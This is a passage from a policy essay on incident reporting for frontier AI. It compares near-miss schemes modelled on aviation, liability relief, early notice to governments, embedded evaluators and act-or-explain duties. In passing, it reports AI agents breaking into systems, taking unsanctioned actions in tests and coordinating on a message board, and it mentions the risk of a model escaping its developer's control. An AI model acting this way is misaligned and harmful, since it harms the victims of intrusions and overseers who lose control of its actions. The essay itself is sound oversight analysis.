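The US aviation regulator set up a scheme for reporting such near-misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts may call with questions. The analysts then remove the names and warn airlines or airports about hazards. The regulator will not fine or suspend people for violations they report within ten days. This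 protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or people with another recent violation.

Several groups want something similar for AI. According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the think tank GovAI, recommends extending reporting to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near-misses. Its recommendations do not represent a consensus of the participants.

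OpenAI's July statement is good evidence that shared reports help, since it led Anthropic to find three break-ins within two days. Other developers could have searched their own records a month sooner if OpenAI had told them about the agents' message board in June. But OpenAI's on-call staff thought the message board was harmless, so they might not have reported it even under a near-miss scheme, which only helps people share dangers they have recognised.

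The number of reports would depend on how a near-miss is defined. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs. If one run in a thousand had contained a near-miss, the company would have had 141 to report, which a small office could read. If near-misses had been as frequent as unsanctioned actions were in AISI's tests, it would have had more than 11,000. Companies could put frequent minor events in a monthly summary and file separate reports only for new kinds of behaviour.

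The aviation scheme would be harder to copy in AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but a detailed account of an AI problem would often reveal which company it came from. Individual engineers would be easier to protect. The Future Society recommends voiding confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting AI hazards to the authorities, and giving company staff a protected way to report outside the normal chain of management.

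Unlike NASA, the Force includes people who may later take a developer that confides in them to court. Clayton said the public wants to know that "the government is the cop on the beat". The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies, sits on the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a new Justice Department group that coordinates prosecutions and lawsuits involving AI and is also the department's main contact with the Force. CAISSI would be closer to NASA's position because it can't punish anyone, but it would first need a permanent leader and more staff.

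Kolt and colleagues propose a different incentive, under which only developers that contribute safety information may receive it from the others. This would discourage free-riding, but it would also leave the least cooperative developers without warnings, and they may need them most. Urgent warnings should probably go to everyone, with the rule applying only to less urgent material.

### Relief from liability

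The Force may now have an answer to Hoefer's worry that candid reports could become evidence against a company. Accounts of its 12 November meeting agree that members discussed legal relief but differ on who would get it.

Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. CNA, citing an administration spokesperson, mentions relief only for providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. The last two accounts therefore describe relief for victims of attacks rather than for the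 developers whose agents might carry them out.

Protecting victims from penalties could still speed up warnings. In most of the summer's incidents, outsiders saw the damage before the developer knew about it. A bank that fears a fine for weak security has a reason to keep a break-in quiet, even though its report might help a developer trace the break-in to its own agent. However, a federal agency's promise not to penalise a company doesn't stop customers from suing it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some legal protection when they share threat information, according to SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan*. But CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December.

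One objection to giving developers relief is that a company with nothing to fear will take less care. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took that side in September, when he refused to let the government become a liability shield for AI companies. But the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that the law can encourage reports without weakening deterrence, as long as the relief is only partial.

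Suppose a hidden incident has a 30% chance of coming to light and would then cost the company $100 million in penalties, so hiding it costs $30 million on average. If the company has to pay $100 million when it reports the incident, it will keep quiet. If it has to pay slightly less than $30 million, it will report. It still expects to lose almost $30 million from any incident, so it has nearly as much reason to prevent one as before. Full immunity would reduce that loss to zero, and the company would have no legal reason to be careful.

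This reasoning assumes that the company knows what its agents have done. A company that doesn't search its logs has nothing to report, and on these numbers it would expect to pay about the same whether or not it looked. Partial relief therefore works best alongside a duty to keep and review logs. The voluntary federal practices for developers already include keeping tamper-resistant logs and strengthening controls before restarting a system that has had an incident.

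The government is also still threatening companies that don't cooperate. Michael said he would use export controls and other powers against them, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A threat can discourage silence only if companies can tell what counts as cooperating. Neither the Force's October warning nor the reported plans for relief set out a scale of penalties, so a developer can't yet tell whether it would be better off reporting.

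### How soon to tell other governments

Foreign governments have asked for faster notice than American companies have given. OpenAI reported the intrusion at Australia's Medicare portal to the country in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. On 13 October Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said his country and others had asked the main AI companies to share details of incidents immediately.

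Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, admitted two days later that the company should have told Australia sooner. He promised to alert those affected once OpenAI was confident an incident had occurred, but gave no deadline. He said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others "just want to know as soon as we know". He supported binding rules under which each government would set its own deadline within common standards.

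A two-stage rule would largely solve the difficulty Lehane identifies. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires essential companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A government that prefers a finished analysis can wait for the final report.

The trigger for the obligation to warn matters more. OpenAI's promise applies only once the company is confident, which can take a long time. If suspicion had been enough, OpenAI might have warned Hugging Face on 17 July, when the two companies first spoke, instead of on 20 July. Many early notices would be wrong, but a portal's owner can use its logs to quickly check a report that an agent may have entered on a particular day.

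Australia waited 84 days to be told of the intrusion. If OpenAI had told Australia on the day it found the intrusion, the wait would have been 10 to 40 days shorter. OpenAI took the rest of that time to find the intrusion, which it did while reviewing 50 petabytes of data after the Hugging Face attack.

Governments also have to provide someone to notify. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed (seven at most) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. International health law requires each country to name an office that WHO can reach at any hour. An equivalent list for AI would cost very little, and would have given OpenAI a better contact than a public mailbox. Chatham House, a London policy institute, also recommends emergency lines between companies and governments, and back-channels between governments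 like the Cold War hotline linking Washington and Moscow. It argues that governments should set up these channels beforehand because in a crisis they mostly use arrangements that already exist.

### Investigators and evaluators inside the companies

Faster reporting does little if nobody detects the incident. Outside evaluators who work inside a developer could help detect incidents, and METR's findings about Anthropic show what such access can add. But the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September is voluntary, and either company could later narrow it.

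An outside evaluator working at OpenAI in June might have connected the May messages with the new alert, but only if the company showed evaluators live security alerts as well as finished models. Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months may also come to share the staff's view of what is normal, as the nurses did when they heard a colleague's answer before checking it. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk.

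Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and have a legal duty to report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. This would fill a gap in existing laws, which require only developers to report. It should also make reporting less risky for evaluators, because a developer can hardly blame them for obeying the law. The effect would be weaker if developers still chose and paid their own evaluators.

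Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. None of the incidents disclosed so far has caused that much harm. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so California might no longer be a second recipient of reports. Anthropic wrote the bill and would be subject to it. Congress is also considering several competing proposals.

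Kupor has suggested that outside auditors could report to a company's board, while government officials keep the power to check. Reports to the board would help with failures like OpenAI's, where the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know what their staff had seen. But a warning that goes only to the board stays inside the company, and the board may have the same commercial reasons to keep quiet.

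Accident investigators need different powers from evaluators who watch for accidents. OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation of July's attack. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself what to examine and can demand evidence. It can't fine anyone, and courts may not use its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though they may use the underlying facts. A similar board for AI could investigate Irregular's tests across all three developers at once. Such investigations often take a year or more, so the board would explain accidents after they happened, not stop them in progress.

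### A duty to answer

In its report, The Future Society warns that reporting rules without enforcement "document incidents faster without preventing them". An act-or-explain duty like the European Systemic Risk Board's is a modest remedy, because whoever receives the warning still decides whether to act.

Aviation has a quicker version, in which the US transport secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation received from the National Transportation Safety Board. In the reply, which the public can read, the secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation and give reasons for any refusal.

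The change would be small for the EU's scientific panel. The AI Office already has to evaluate an alert within two weeks, so the Commission could amend its regulation to require a short written explanation whenever the Office closes an alert without acting. The Office could send the explanation to the panel and the board of member states, and publish a version without confidential details. The American statement on cryptography shows that a government can announce its conclusion without revealing the weakness.

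Extending the duty to warnings from outside evaluators would require deciding who is entitled to an answer, because officials could not write a reasoned reply to everyone. A law could limit the right to registered evaluators, such as those in Anthropic's bill, and require them to attach their evidence. The duty would probably have helped most in cases like Rajan's speech or Médecins Sans Frontières' warnings about Ebola, where the recipient heard the warning and disagreed. Having to give reasons might have forced WHO to compare its view of the epidemic with that of the doctors treating patients, although WHO could still have kept its view.

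A written reply is also too slow for an agent that is already inside a network. Chatham House proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically when an event meets conditions set in advance. A government could then demand data quickly or impose temporary limits on a system, subject to the courts and to rules on openness. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts is similar. If the on-call staff had followed it on 27 June, the test might have stopped, but only if someone had classed the alert as severe. Automatic rules still depend on someone's judgement of how severe an alert is, and staff may hesitate to class one as severe if they know that doing so will halt expensive work.

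### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Step it repairs | Supporting evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lead agency for all alarms | Telling | In July, two companies each held half the evidence; a sole owner can't wait for others | One agency's mistake or political caution stops every alarm |
| Several agencies, divided by subject | Recognising | Specialists know their own field; three US offices jointly assessed the cryptography findings | Each agency takes a mixed case for another's |
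| Confidential near-miss reports | Telling | Aviation's scheme; OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to three break-ins | Too many trivial reports, and too few developers for anonymity |
| Partial relief from liability | Telling | Models in which monitors speak sooner when they lose less by it | Too much relief weakens the incentive to take care |
| Early notice to affected governments | Telling | Same-day notice would have saved Australia 10 to 40 days | More false alarms, and no effect on slow detection |
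| Evaluators inside developers, with a duty to report | Noticing, recognising and telling | METR's findings at Anthropic | Evaluators depend on the developer or adopt its assumptions |
| Independent accident investigators | Recognising, in later cases | METR's limited scope at OpenAI; aviation's safety board | Findings arrive too late for the incident itself |
| A duty to act or explain | Acting | High compliance with the European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations | Formulaic excuses, especially if replies are secret |
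| Powers that preset conditions trigger | Acting | Case histories in which officials hesitated | False alarms halt useful work, or staff avoid the label that triggers a halt |
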